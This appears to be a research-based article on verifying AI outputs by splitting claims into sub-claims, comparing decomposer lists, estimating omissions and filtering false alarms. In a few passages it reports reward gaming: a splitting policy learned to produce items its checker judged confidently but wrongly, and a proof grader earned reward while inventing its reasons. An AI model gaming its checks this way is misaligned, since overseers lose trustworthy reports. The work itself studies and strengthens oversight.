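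The alternative is a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. To test whether A times B equals C, the reviewer picks a random column of zeros and ones. She multiplies it by B and the result by A, then separately multiplies the original column by C, and compares the two results. If C contains any error, the results differ at least half the time, so q is 0.5. She runs the test five times, with a new random column each time. The total effort is the same as for the complete check. The targets are at most 5 per cent false acceptance and at least 90 per cent true acceptance.

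| Review | False claims pass at most | True claims pass at least |
|---|---|---|
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| One complete check | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| One complete check, half the assumed load | 3.4% | 96.6% |

Only the five random checks meet both targets in the original comparison. A complete multiplication exposes every error if the reviewer does it properly, but in the model she has only a 93.8 per cent chance of doing so. In the worst case, a false answer passes whenever she slips, so the bound on false acceptance is the remaining 6.2 per cent. Each small check is weaker, but a wrong answer must pass all five to be accepted. Five is the only number of random checks that meets both targets, because with four the bound on false acceptance is 6.5 per cent, and with six the bound on true acceptance falls below 90 per cent.

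The table's last row shows how much this depends on the load assumed for the complete check. A check's "load" is how much the reviewer must read and keep in mind, and in the model her reliability falls as load rises. Zhang and colleagues assigned the complete check a load of 0.20 and each small check a load between 0.010 and 0.014. At a load of 0.10, the complete check would also meet both targets, and it would pass more true claims than the five small checks. A more expert reviewer can also remove the advantage of splitting, because she copes better with a heavy load.

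Nobody has measured these loads. The three researchers make clear that the human reliabilities in the comparison come from an assumed formula with made-up values. They also say that the bounds show which review has a guarantee, not which one makes fewer errors in practice. The comparison therefore shows that splitting can beat a complete check with the same reviewer effort, but not how often it does.

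### Ordinary sub-claims are weaker than random checks

Each of the five matrix checks tests the whole answer. An error anywhere in C has at least an even chance of showing up in each check, which is why repeating the check works so well. Ordinary sub-claims cover only part of the answer, so in the warehouse example, checking the old site's rent won't reveal an error in the haulage estimate, even if it's done five times.

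The conference schedule is closer to an ordinary list, for which random checks work poorly. If there are 100 requirements and a reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time, she would need 332 passed checks to reduce the chance of accepting a faulty schedule to 5 per cent. Checking all 100 requirements once would be enough if she made no mistakes, but at 90 per cent reliability a perfect schedule would have only about a 0.003 per cent chance of passing every check. A program is better suited to comparing times because it can make all 100 comparisons without errors from fatigue.

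The organizer knows her list is complete because the rules for a valid schedule are fixed, but a model-written list of sub-claims has no such guarantee. If every decomposer omits the cold room for the frozen food, q is 1 for that error, and extra checks don't help. The bounds don't apply to such a list unless someone can show that any error in the claim has a known chance of making some item fail. Zhang and colleagues take this as an input and give no method for obtaining it from free-form discussion. They add that a reviewer's average success rate isn't enough to establish c either, because a model might present accurate evidence in a way that makes the check harder to do correctly.

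They also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another without any fixed checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered multiple-choice questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, challenged the weakest part of each argument before accepting or rejecting it. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67 per cent of Sonnet's correct first answers unchanged and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. When a checker is no more likely to accept correct answers than wrong ones, there is no reason to expect more rounds of the same questioning to help. No people took part, so these results can't supply the missing human figures.

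### The links between the pieces

Splitting a claim also creates a task that wasn't visible in the whole claim, which is to check that the parts are comparable. Suppose the old warehouse's 5.0 million includes sales tax and the new one's 3.2 million does not. If two experts each check one figure against its own documents, both will approve. Someone reading the complete report might notice the mismatch at once.

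*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) describes an answer as a network. The points are the answer's sub-claims and the people or things it names. The lines are the dependencies that must hold for the answer to be coherent, such as dates being in the right order or two items referring to the same person. A supervisor who sees only the text has to work out this network from it. Even if each point takes a fixed time to check, the supervisor must also check every line for consistency, so the work grows at least in proportion to the number of lines.

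They argue that in ordinary language the links between sub-claims multiply faster than the sub-claims themselves, so that beyond a modest number of sub-claims a supervisor with a limited budget must take samples or give up on checking everything. They did not count the links in real texts. The upper limit is one link for every pair, and five items form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and twenty form 190. In many reports most pairs are unrelated, but the conference schedule, with only ten sessions, comes near the limit. Of its 100 requirements, 90 are about pairs of sessions that might clash over a room or a speaker.

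Where a claim is split therefore matters as much as how many times it is split. If 20 items fall into four groups of five, and the groups affect each other only through their conclusions, there are at most 40 links inside the groups and 6 between them, instead of 190. For the warehouse, it makes sense to keep both site costs in one item and ask whether the new site is 1.8 million cheaper when both costs are calculated on the same basis. The link could instead be a separate item ("both figures exclude sales tax"), but that would make the list longer.

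### What grain size suits a machine

Experiments on how finely to split have mostly used machine checkers, with mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the checker that later decomposers trained against, split claims into two to four facts each and found almost no change in GPT-4's performance. Some specialised checkers improved and others got worse. Because splitting took two to four times as much computing, the paper advised against it until it clearly improved accuracy.

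In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) investigated why such results occur. They compared the splitting methods from FActScore, VeriScore and Wice. VeriScore keeps only statements that evidence could settle, and Wice was written for Wikipedia claims. They searched for evidence separately for each sub-claim. The scores below are balanced accuracy in per cent, where 50 is chance.

| Text | Machine checker | Unsplit | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
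|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

FActScore splits most finely, into 3.9 items per Wikipedia claim and 8.7 per ChatGPT answer, compared with 2.6 and 5.1 for VeriScore. It did worst in three of the table's four rows. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and harm strong ones, because simpler items help a strong checker little, while splitting still introduces errors. The table only partly supports this, since AlignScore gained two points on a score near chance, and GPT-4o-mini also gained two points with VeriScore's coarser lists.

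The quality of the sub-claims seems to matter at least as much as their number. Hu and colleagues found that FActScore often broke simple facts into redundant fragments, while VeriScore tended to drop context, such as the causal link or contrast between two statements. They then had a model look for these faults and revise the lists of sub-claims. On the ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with FActScore's lists rose from 57.9 to 67.0 per cent, slightly above its score on the unsplit text. On a set of political claims, the same revision raised accuracy by only half a percentage point.

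Pieces can also be too coarse, as in the APOE4 example. Magomere and colleagues repeatedly found this problem among the claims their system had misjudged.

The best claim size depends on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) took human-written single facts, merged them in pairs to make claims of 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts, and also broke them into near-trivial fragments such as "String exists". They measured each checker's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With search results as evidence, confidence was highest at one fact per claim for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, two for an older 7-billion-parameter Llama, and four for a small model trained for fact-checking.

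Lu and colleagues used this to train a policy that decides, for each item, whether to split it again. Its reward is the change in the checker's confidence. For claims of two or four facts, confidence rose by an average of 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with four existing splitting methods. Accuracy rose by 0.12, but only on text from the search service Perplexity. On text from ChatGPT, the checker's confidence rose but its accuracy did not. For four-fact claims with search results, the checker was right 65 per cent of the time, against 81 to 89 per cent with the existing methods. The policy had learned to write items that the checker judged with high confidence, including some that it judged incorrectly.

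These were all small or older models, so the particular sizes will be out of date. The finding that checkers differ probably carries over to people, though none of these experiments measured that. A structural engineer may take in a page of load calculations as one item, while a generalist needs it split into six.

### When to stop splitting

The starting point should be the unsplit claim, because a complete check has no missing items and no broken links. If an expert can read the whole output in the time available and reliably judge it, nothing is gained by splitting. Otherwise, it is worth splitting an item further only if all of the following are true:

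- The person or program who will get the item can't judge it reliably as it stands.
- The pieces, including any links between them that need checking, are easier to judge in total than the item was.
- Each piece has evidence of its own that could show it to be wrong.
- The list is still short enough for most true claims to pass.

The last condition can be calculated. If each item is judged correctly with probability p, and at least a share A of true claims should pass, the list can have at most ln A / ln p items. If 90 per cent of true claims should pass, the limit is 2 items at 95 per cent reliability, 5 at 98 per cent, 10 at 99 per cent and 105 at 99.9 per cent. Sums and date comparisons that a program does exactly hardly count towards the limit. A team can estimate p by mixing in items whose answers it already knows, although this gives an average and not the guaranteed minimum that Zhang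 and colleagues require. If the list is too long, rechecking failed items is usually better than dropping items from the list, since a dropped item may be the false one.

In the warehouse report, the haulage estimate of 0.3 million is a single item. A logistics manager who has run similar routes can compare it with last year's bills, so it doesn't need splitting. An accountant without that experience might need it split into the number of trips, the distance and the price per kilometre, each with its own document. Splitting the number of trips by weekday would give her five more chances to make a mistake without adding any information about the cost.

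## Comparing the sub-claims of several decomposers

In the battery example, everything on decomposer A's list was true, but the list left out a cost. Suppose the company runs a second decomposer, B, on the same report, and B lists the price, the savings and the division as A did, but adds "running costs are negligible". An expert who checks this finds a maintenance contract for $60,000 a year. That reduces the net saving to $290,000 a year and lengthens payback to 4.1 years, so the claim that payback takes under four years is false.

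B did not detect the error. It wrote down an assumption that the report relied on, which gave the expert something to look up.

### Matching the lists

The decomposers have to run separately, each with the claim and the report but no other decomposer's list. If B had started from A's list, it might have refined the three items without adding any, and agreement between the two lists would mean little.

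1. Rewrite each item so that it stands alone, and record which decomposer wrote it.
2. For any two items that might match, ask whether the second must be true if the first is, and whether the first must be true if the second is. If both answers are yes, the items say the same thing and one of them can go.
3. If only one answer is yes, one item is stronger than the other. Keep the weaker one if the claim needs no more than that.
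4. If the two items can't both be true, mark them as a conflict.
5. Mark the remaining items as found by one decomposer only.

A language model can do most of this matching, but similar wording doesn't reliably show that two items make the same claim. "Running costs are negligible" and "running costs are not negligible" differ by one word but contradict each other. "Maintenance will cost next to nothing" means nearly the same as the first but shares hardly any words with it. One decomposer's item can also match several of another's combined. If B had split the savings into $250,000 from lower peak charges and $100,000 from storing solar power, those two items together would match A's single item of $350,000. A program that compares items only in pairs would report all three as unmatched.

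Step 3 can prevent a false rejection. "Negligible" is vague, and the claim doesn't need running costs to be negligible. Payback takes under four years if the net saving is more than $300,000 a year, so running costs only have to stay below $50,000 a year. If they were $40,000, an expert could reasonably reject "negligible", although payback would take 3.9 years and the claim would be true. It is better to replace "negligible" with the $50,000 limit before the expert sees the item. She should also confirm that the $350,000 saving is before running costs, since otherwise she would subtract them twice.

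Suppose B's list also describes the price slightly differently. The comparison then looks like this:

| Subject | Decomposer A | Decomposer B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.2 million with installation | $1.2 million before installation | conflict |
| Savings | $350,000 a year | $350,000 a year | shared |
| Division | about 3.4 years | about 3.4 years | shared |
| Running costs | nothing | negligible | only B |

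### What each group tells the expert

A conflict means at least one decomposer has misread something, and it shows where to look. Here a machine checker can open the supplier's quotation, find installation among the priced items, and resolve the conflict without the expert.

An item that only one decomposer found could be a premise the others missed or padding. A reviewer can tell which by supposing the item is false and checking whether the claim could still be true. B's item about running costs matters because high running costs would make payback take longer. If B had listed "the battery is grey", the item could be dropped, because the claim could still be true of a green battery.

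Sub-claims that several decomposers list are the easiest to misread. If two decomposers both list the savings, that is some evidence that the claim depends on the savings, but no evidence that the savings figure is right, because both took it from the same report. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) proves more generally that if several AI agents all rely on the same flawed representation of an item, their outputs can't show whether their consensus is correct, however many agents there are.

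Repeated attempts by the same model can agree on a wrong answer. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt 434 tasks from banking, law and consulting ten times each, then compared the attempts on 1,692 points that the official marking criteria covered. All ten attempts agreed on 917 points, and 34 per cent of those agreed answers were wrong. They recorded "absent" as the answer when an attempt didn't address a point, so a requirement that all ten overlooked also counts as agreement.

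The attempts disagreed on the other 775 points. At least one attempt was right on 74 per cent of these, but the most common answer was right on only 47 per cent. A vote would therefore have discarded many correct answers that checking the source files might have identified.

The researchers built a checking system called VeriHarness around this difference. One copy of the model settles disputes between attempts by opening files and redoing calculations. Another copy, which can't see the first one's work, looks for evidence against the answers that all attempts share and for requirements that they all missed. A third run combines the findings and corrects the work. Over five sets of tasks, Claude's average score rose from 49.6 for a single attempt to 54.3 with only the first kind of check, 52.6 with only the second, and 56.1 with both. When one run did both jobs, the score was 55.3. Separating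 the jobs seems to help a little, perhaps because a single run focuses on the disputes and checks the shared answers less carefully.

These scores measure the quality of the corrected work, and no experts took part. For a list of sub-claims, the scores suggest that shared items and conflicting items need different treatment, and that agreement between decomposers is not a reason to skip a check.

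### Keeping every item or only the shared ones

If the expert had received only the shared items, she would not have learned about running costs. A short formula shows how general this problem is.

Take all the errors that a good list of sub-claims would expose. Let h be the share that falls in the ensemble's shared blind spot, so that no decomposer lists an item that would expose them. Let m be the chance that a single decomposer misses any one of the other errors. If the decomposers miss those other errors independently, the share of all errors that k decomposers miss is

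h + (1 − h) × mᵏ

This applies when the expert gets every item that any decomposer listed. If she gets only the items that appear on all k lists, an error stays hidden as soon as one decomposer misses it, and the share is h + (1 − h) × (1 − (1 − m)ᵏ). With h at 10 per cent and m at 30 per cent, the two policies give these results:

| Decomposers | Errors missed, keeping every item | Errors missed, keeping only items on all lists |
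|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 55.9% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 69.1% |
| 4 | 10.7% | 78.4% |

Extra decomposers make the second policy worse. A compromise that keeps items on at least two of three lists would miss 29.4 per cent, slightly better than using one decomposer but much worse than keeping everything. Chang and Zhang recommend letting agents nominate items separately, judging every nominated item, and recording which agents nominated it.

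Adding a second decomposer halves the share of errors missed, while adding a fourth lowers it by less than 2 percentage points. Adding more can't bring the share below 10 per cent, because all the decomposers miss those errors. Whether a third or fourth is worth paying for depends on how much an expert's time costs and how much harm a missed error does.

To estimate h and m, a team needs past outputs whose errors it knows, for example from whole checks. It counts how many of those errors one, two and three decomposers would have exposed. In the table, the second decomposer lowers the miss rate by 18.9 points and the third by 5.7, or 30 per cent as much, which gives m. If the gains keep shrinking at that rate, all further decomposers together would remove another 2.4 points, leaving h at 10 per cent. Planted errors can also be used, but they may be easier to notice than natural ones, which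 would make the estimates too low.

The formula probably underestimates the share of missed errors even with the right averages, because it uses the same miss rate for every error outside the blind spot. Suppose instead that a decomposer misses half of these errors 10 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent of the time. The average miss rate is still 30 per cent, but four decomposers together now miss 12.8 per cent of all errors, because all four are more likely to miss the same hard ones.

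Keeping every sub-claim also makes the list longer, so the checker wrongly rejects more true claims. If one decomposer lists 12 items and another lists 10, with 8 in common, the combined list has 14. If a checker judges each item correctly 99 per cent of the time and her mistakes are independent, she would pass 87 per cent of true claims with all 14 items and 92 per cent with only the 8 shared ones.

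Results from combining checkers show how large this effect can be. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) tested three checkers on an AI system's answers to 185 expert-level questions. The researchers' own checker, also called Theoria, rewrites an answer as small steps and judges each one. The other two, the language models Claude Opus and Codex, read the whole answer and gave it a single score. Each checker accepted 105 answers, of which 96 to 98 were right. The researchers then combined the verdicts in three ways.

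| An answer passes if | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| all three checkers accept it | 65 | 2 |
| at least two accept it | 102 | 7 |
| at least one accepts it | 125 | 15 |

Keeping every sub-claim is similar to the method in the first row, because a sub-claim from any decomposer can block the claim. That method accepted only two wrong answers, but it also rejected about 90 of the AI system's 155 correct ones.

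The solution is to keep every item, but to reject the claim over a failed item only after someone confirms that the claim depends on it. In the battery report, this check takes one subtraction and one division. Voting among decomposers is a poor substitute because it removes rare items, including any missing premise that most decomposers overlooked.

Majority votes can do worse than the best single model, even on ordinary questions with fixed answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

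### Estimating what every list left out

The overlap between two lists also provides an estimate of what neither contains. Take the lists of 12 and 10 items with 8 in common, and suppose that the claim needs all 14 of the different items. The first decomposer found 8 of the 10 items on the second list, or 80 per cent. If it found 80 per cent of all the items the claim needs, its 12 items imply a total of 15. The two lists contain 14, so one is missing. In general, the estimated total is

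first list × second list ÷ items in common

Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some animals, then later count the marked ones in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish migrated into a Danish fjord. They point out that it works whenever two or more people or agents search for a finite number of things.

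They also found that the usual estimates are often too small. The counts here are too low for a precise estimate anyway. If both lists are random selections of the needed items, an overlap of 8 is equally likely with a total of 14 or 15, and about half as likely with 17. If every total was equally plausible beforehand, the expected total is 16.5. So the lists could easily be complete, or they could lack three items.

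*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers have used the method since 1992. Several inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap in the defects they find gives an estimate of how many remain. The team can use this estimate to decide whether to inspect the document again. An expert with lists of sub-claims from several decomposers is in a similar position, except that the software inspectors are people.

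Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, compared capture-recapture estimates with the actual number of defects in real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report underestimates, which they attribute to assumptions that software development doesn't fully meet. They tried to correct the estimates with a factor based on past experience. A team that keeps records of its whole checks could correct its estimates for decomposers in the same way.

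The simple formula assumes that every defect is equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest version multiplies the number of defects that only one inspector found by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of inspectors, and adds the result to the number of different defects found. If four decomposers list 18 different items and 4 of these appear on only one list, the estimated total is 18 + 4 × 3/4 = 21, so three items would be missing from all the lists.

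A team can use the same count to decide whether to run another decomposer. Chang and Zhang show that if the agents are interchangeable, the next one will add, on average, at most the number of items that only one agent found divided by the number of agents. Here that is 4/4, or one new item, though a different kind of decomposer could add more.

All these estimates have trouble counting errors in a blind spot that the decomposers share. With 100 errors and the earlier figures of 10 per cent for h and 30 per cent for m, each of two decomposers exposes 63 errors, and about 44 of these are the same. The formula gives 63 × 63 ÷ 44.1, or 90 errors in total. Together the decomposers expose about 82, so the estimate suggests that 8 are missing when the real number is 18. The estimate omits the ten errors in the blind spot because neither decomposer exposes them.

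Chang and Zhang propose treating the result as a minimum. With 4 items only on the first list, 2 only on the second and 8 on both, at least 4 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1 item is missing, provided that the second decomposer is at least as likely to find a needed item the first one found as one it missed. This condition usually holds when some items are easier to find than others, but it can fail when decomposers specialise. If one looks only for costs and the other only for legal conditions, their lists may together cover everything but hardly overlap, and the formula will then give a large number of missing items.

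Matching mistakes distort the estimate too. If the program fails to recognise two of the eight shared items as the same, the overlap drops to 6, the estimated total rises to 20, and four items appear to be missing instead of one. Padding must also be removed before the calculation, because the decomposers aren't supposed to find it.

Even a perfect comparison of lists can't show that nothing is missing. In Chang and Zhang's setting, where AI reviewers select papers for a human expert, the remedy is for the expert to read a random sample of the papers that no reviewer selected. Unlisted sub-claims can't be sampled this way because no one has a collection of them. The nearest equivalent is for an expert to check a few randomly chosen outputs in full and note which necessary sub-claims were missing from the combined list.

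### How often models make the same mistakes

Working separately does not guarantee independent mistakes. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program from one specification. Most versions were very reliable, but across a million test cases, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. This happened without any copying, because some parts of the problem were easier to get wrong than others.

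Language models have more in common than those students, since they learn from overlapping text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

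More accurate models had more of their mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. This pattern is a problem for anyone building an ensemble, because the best decomposers may also share the most mistakes.

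The errors in the Theoria study look more independent at first. Between them, the three checkers wrongly accepted answers to 15 questions, but all three erred on only two. Theoria and Claude Opus shared 2 of the 14 errors that either made. The overlap was 4 out of 11 for Theoria and Codex, and the same for Opus and Codex. Saldivar and Slivinski conclude that the methods complement each other.

The AI system gave 30 wrong answers, and each checker accepted seven or eight of them in this count. If the checkers had accepted wrong answers independently, each pair would have had about two in common. Theoria and Opus had about that many, while the two pairs that include Codex had twice as many. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be luck, but it suggests that a different way of checking can make errors close to independent, at least for some pairs.

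VeriHarness provides a rough estimate of how often repeated runs of a single model all fail. If 34 per cent of the points on which the ten attempts agreed were wrong, and 26 per cent of the disputed points had no right answer among the ten, then all ten attempts were wrong on about 30 per cent of points. More runs of the same model would probably not have fixed many of these.

None of these figures can serve directly as h for an ensemble of decomposers, because they come from models that answered questions or judged answers, while a decomposer decides what to ask. Two models that answer a question wrongly may also choose different wrong answers, which warns of a mistake, but if two decomposers both leave out running costs, comparing their lists won't reveal the omission. The important figure for decomposers is how often both miss the same item, and the 60 per cent that Kim and colleagues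 found doesn't measure that.

On the other hand, listing a premise can be easier than evaluating it. B could mention running costs without knowing what maintenance costs, so decomposers might omit the same premise less often than solvers give the same wrong answer. The warning against assuming independence still applies. A team that wants to know how often its decomposers share omissions has to measure that on its own kind of reports.

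### Making decomposers usefully different

Using models from different companies probably reduces shared omissions somewhat. In Kim and colleagues' larger data set, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a basic architecture with about 8. Both differences are small next to the 29-point gap between average and random agreement. Goel and colleagues add that even a very different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make mistakes less alike.

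Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose among models. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. If the second text adds little to the compressed size after the first, the two share many patterns. They adjusted for texts that merely use similar characters, then tested whether the models made the same mistakes on ten other sets of questions.

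Pairs of models whose texts differed most in structure had about half as much excess overlap in their mistakes as the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum), though they still shared more mistakes than expected by chance. Differences in meaning made almost no difference to the overlap, which was 0.139 for the pairs that differed most and 0.141 for those that differed least. Two models can therefore give answers that seem different and still make the same mistakes. The tests used question answering, so for decomposers the method can shortlist candidates to try on real reports.

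Changing only a prompt's wording is a weaker measure. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which different prompts and more random sampling did not make one model's code more varied. Three paraphrases of "list what this claim depends on" will probably yield three similar lists.

Changing the format of the task can have a larger effect, even with the same model. Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs and had GPT-5.5 look for it in two formats. In the first, the model judged the whole proof. In the second, it saw the proof as a series of states, each listing what had been established so far, and checked whether the reason given for each change of state justified that change. An assumption introduced without a reason appears as an unexplained change.

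The model caught 29 of 32 hidden premises with the step format and 20 when it judged the whole proof. It caught 19 of 20 arithmetic errors with either format. This is encouraging for decomposition, since lists of sub-claims tend to omit hidden premises. A decomposer that had to account for every change between "the battery costs $1.2 million" and "payback takes 3.4 years" would have to explain why the full $350,000 counts as the yearly gain. However, the errors in the proofs were planted, and a machine did all the checking.

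The decomposers can also start from different places. One can read the report from beginning to end and list what each part contributes to the claim, but it is likely to miss whatever the report omits. A second can see only the claim and list what would have to be true of any battery that pays for itself in four years. A third can assume that the claim turned out to be false and suggest why. A fourth can work through a list of costs from similar projects, such as installation, maintenance, insurance and replacement parts.

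The VeriHarness results give some support to the last two. The copy of the model that challenged shared answers never refuted a correct one, but it missed many wrong ones. In about 70 per cent of the shared errors it missed, it had checked an intermediate result, found it correct, and overlooked an error in a later step. Zhang, Han and colleagues gave the system short guides to common errors in reports and spreadsheets. Without these guides, Claude's average score fell from 56.1 to 53.8. When the system wrote its own guides from past failures, two separate versions ended up with the same instruction not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the answer shared by all the attempts.

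Such guides bring in knowledge from outside the ensemble, so they can catch omissions that its models share, which another run of the same model can't. For the frozen-food warehouse, a checklist from someone who has moved a cold store would include the cold room, even if every model had overlooked it. It still helps to have at least two general decomposers alongside the specialised ones, because specialists' lists are supposed to differ, so their overlap is weak evidence about what is missing.

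## Choosing which outputs and sub-claims the expert reads

Keeping every item from several lists gives machine checkers more chances to raise false alarms, so an expert who receives every flag will spend much of her time on problems that don't exist.

Asking a model to look for problems produces even more flags. In a talk called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that GPT-5 lists many issues when told to report everything it can find in a code change. It catches more real bugs that way, but a smaller share of its reports are right. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), on a model that critiques code, noted that long critiques tend to get better ratings for completeness, so raters recorded invented bugs and nitpicks separately.

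The share of false alarms can be very large. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors, and only 6.1 per cent of its reports were right, so an expert would have read about 16 reports for each real error. Later in 2025, *To Err Is Human* had experts review 316 possible mistakes that a GPT-5 checker had flagged in published AI papers, and they confirmed 263 (83 per cent). The tests aren't directly comparable, because the second one counted any objective mistake, however small.

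One way to remove false alarms is to have a model test each proposed error before an expert sees it.

### Proposing errors and testing them

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built OSVerify, which works this way. They expected a model to be better at checking a specific suspected error than at finding one, because finding one means searching the whole solution.

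A wrong solution from their test data illustrates the difference. The problem is about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution includes the claim that every cut must then run right across the large rectangle. A reader working alone has to single out this claim and doubt it. But if someone proposes a counterexample, the reader can confirm it with a quick sketch. One counterexample is a square with one wide rectangle on top and two small squares below. The vertical cut stops halfway up, and no three pieces share a corner.

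OSVerify has five steps.

1. **Split.** A model divides the solution into two consecutive parts, then divides each part again, up to a set depth. Depth two gives at most seven pieces: the whole solution, two halves and four quarters. The model stops earlier if a part is too simple to split.
2. **Propose.** For each piece, a model called the proposer reads the problem and the complete solution, but concentrates on that piece. It lists possible errors, says where each one is, and explains how it would undermine the result. The system merges identical proposals.
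3. **Validate.** A validator, usually the same model with different instructions, takes one proposed error at a time, along with the complete solution. It labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial", and does this 16 times.
4. **Score.** Each proposed error scores the share of runs that called it substantial. The solution gets the highest score among its proposed errors, or zero if there are none.
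5. **Apply the threshold.** The system rejects the solution if its score reaches the threshold. Everything else goes to the expert.

Suppose a solution has three proposed errors, which the validator calls substantial in 2, 5 and 15 of the 16 runs. The solution's score is the highest of these rates, 15/16 or 0.94, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject it. The average would be 0.46, although one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes another system for mathematical research with a similar rule. The system rejects a proof that has one concrete fatal defect, however many reviews approve of the proof in general terms.

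Using the highest score has the same drawback as using long lists of sub-claims, because each extra proposal is another chance to reject a valid solution by mistake. The validator therefore has to be very reliable if the proposer makes many proposals.

Nie and colleagues let only the proposer run that checks the whole solution report that a required part is missing, because a fragment nearly always looks incomplete. The same arrangement would suit a list of sub-claims, with one run checking whether the list is sufficient and the others checking individual items.

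The validator also needs instructions on how strict to be. On one test set, a missing non-trivial argument counted as substantial. On another, the instructions allowed expert-level sketches, so the same gap could be minor. For the warehouse report, a team might treat a rounding difference as minor unless it changes the saving by more than 50,000 euros.

Earlier systems had related second stages that reviewed the checker's criticisms. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for Mathematical Olympiad problems that reviewed its checker's bug reports because some of the bugs weren't real. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model being trained to grade proofs could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the reasons. They trained a second model to judge whether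 the reported issues existed and justified the score, and used its judgments in the grader's reward. The average quality of the grader's explanations, as rated by that same second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of grading accuracy.

Nie and colleagues tested their expectation with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 at separating valid from invalid solutions and 0.90 at separating substantial errors from other proposed errors. The result supports their expectation, but the labels used for scoring came from people for the solutions and from GPT-6 Astra for the proposed errors.

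### Results with at most 5 per cent false rejection

Nie and colleagues call their goal "one-sided" because they first limit false rejections and then try to reject as many invalid solutions as possible. They compared OSVerify with voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the share of "reject" votes is the score. The percentages below are the shares of invalid solutions each method rejected, with gpt-oss-120b and a 5 per cent limit on false rejections.

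| Test set | Valid / invalid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 50 / 58 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 37 / 163 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35 / 59 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

On the three sets, an expert using OSVerify would have read 52, 50 and 34 per cent fewer invalid solutions than with voting, an average of 46 per cent. Training the validator by reinforcement learning on 1,687 proposed errors raised the average to 57 per cent. Most of that improvement was on Putnam100, and about 62 per cent of the training examples came from Putnam problems.

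On Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval, rejecting a solution whenever at least one of its 16 whole-solution votes was negative would have exceeded even a 10 per cent limit on rejecting valid solutions.

Splitting helped up to about depth two, and deeper splitting added little. Extra validation votes helped most under strict limits on false rejections. With no false rejections allowed on FirstProof-Eval, going from 10 to 30 votes raised the share of invalid solutions rejected from 38.7 to 56.5 per cent. With a 10 per cent limit, a few votes were usually enough.

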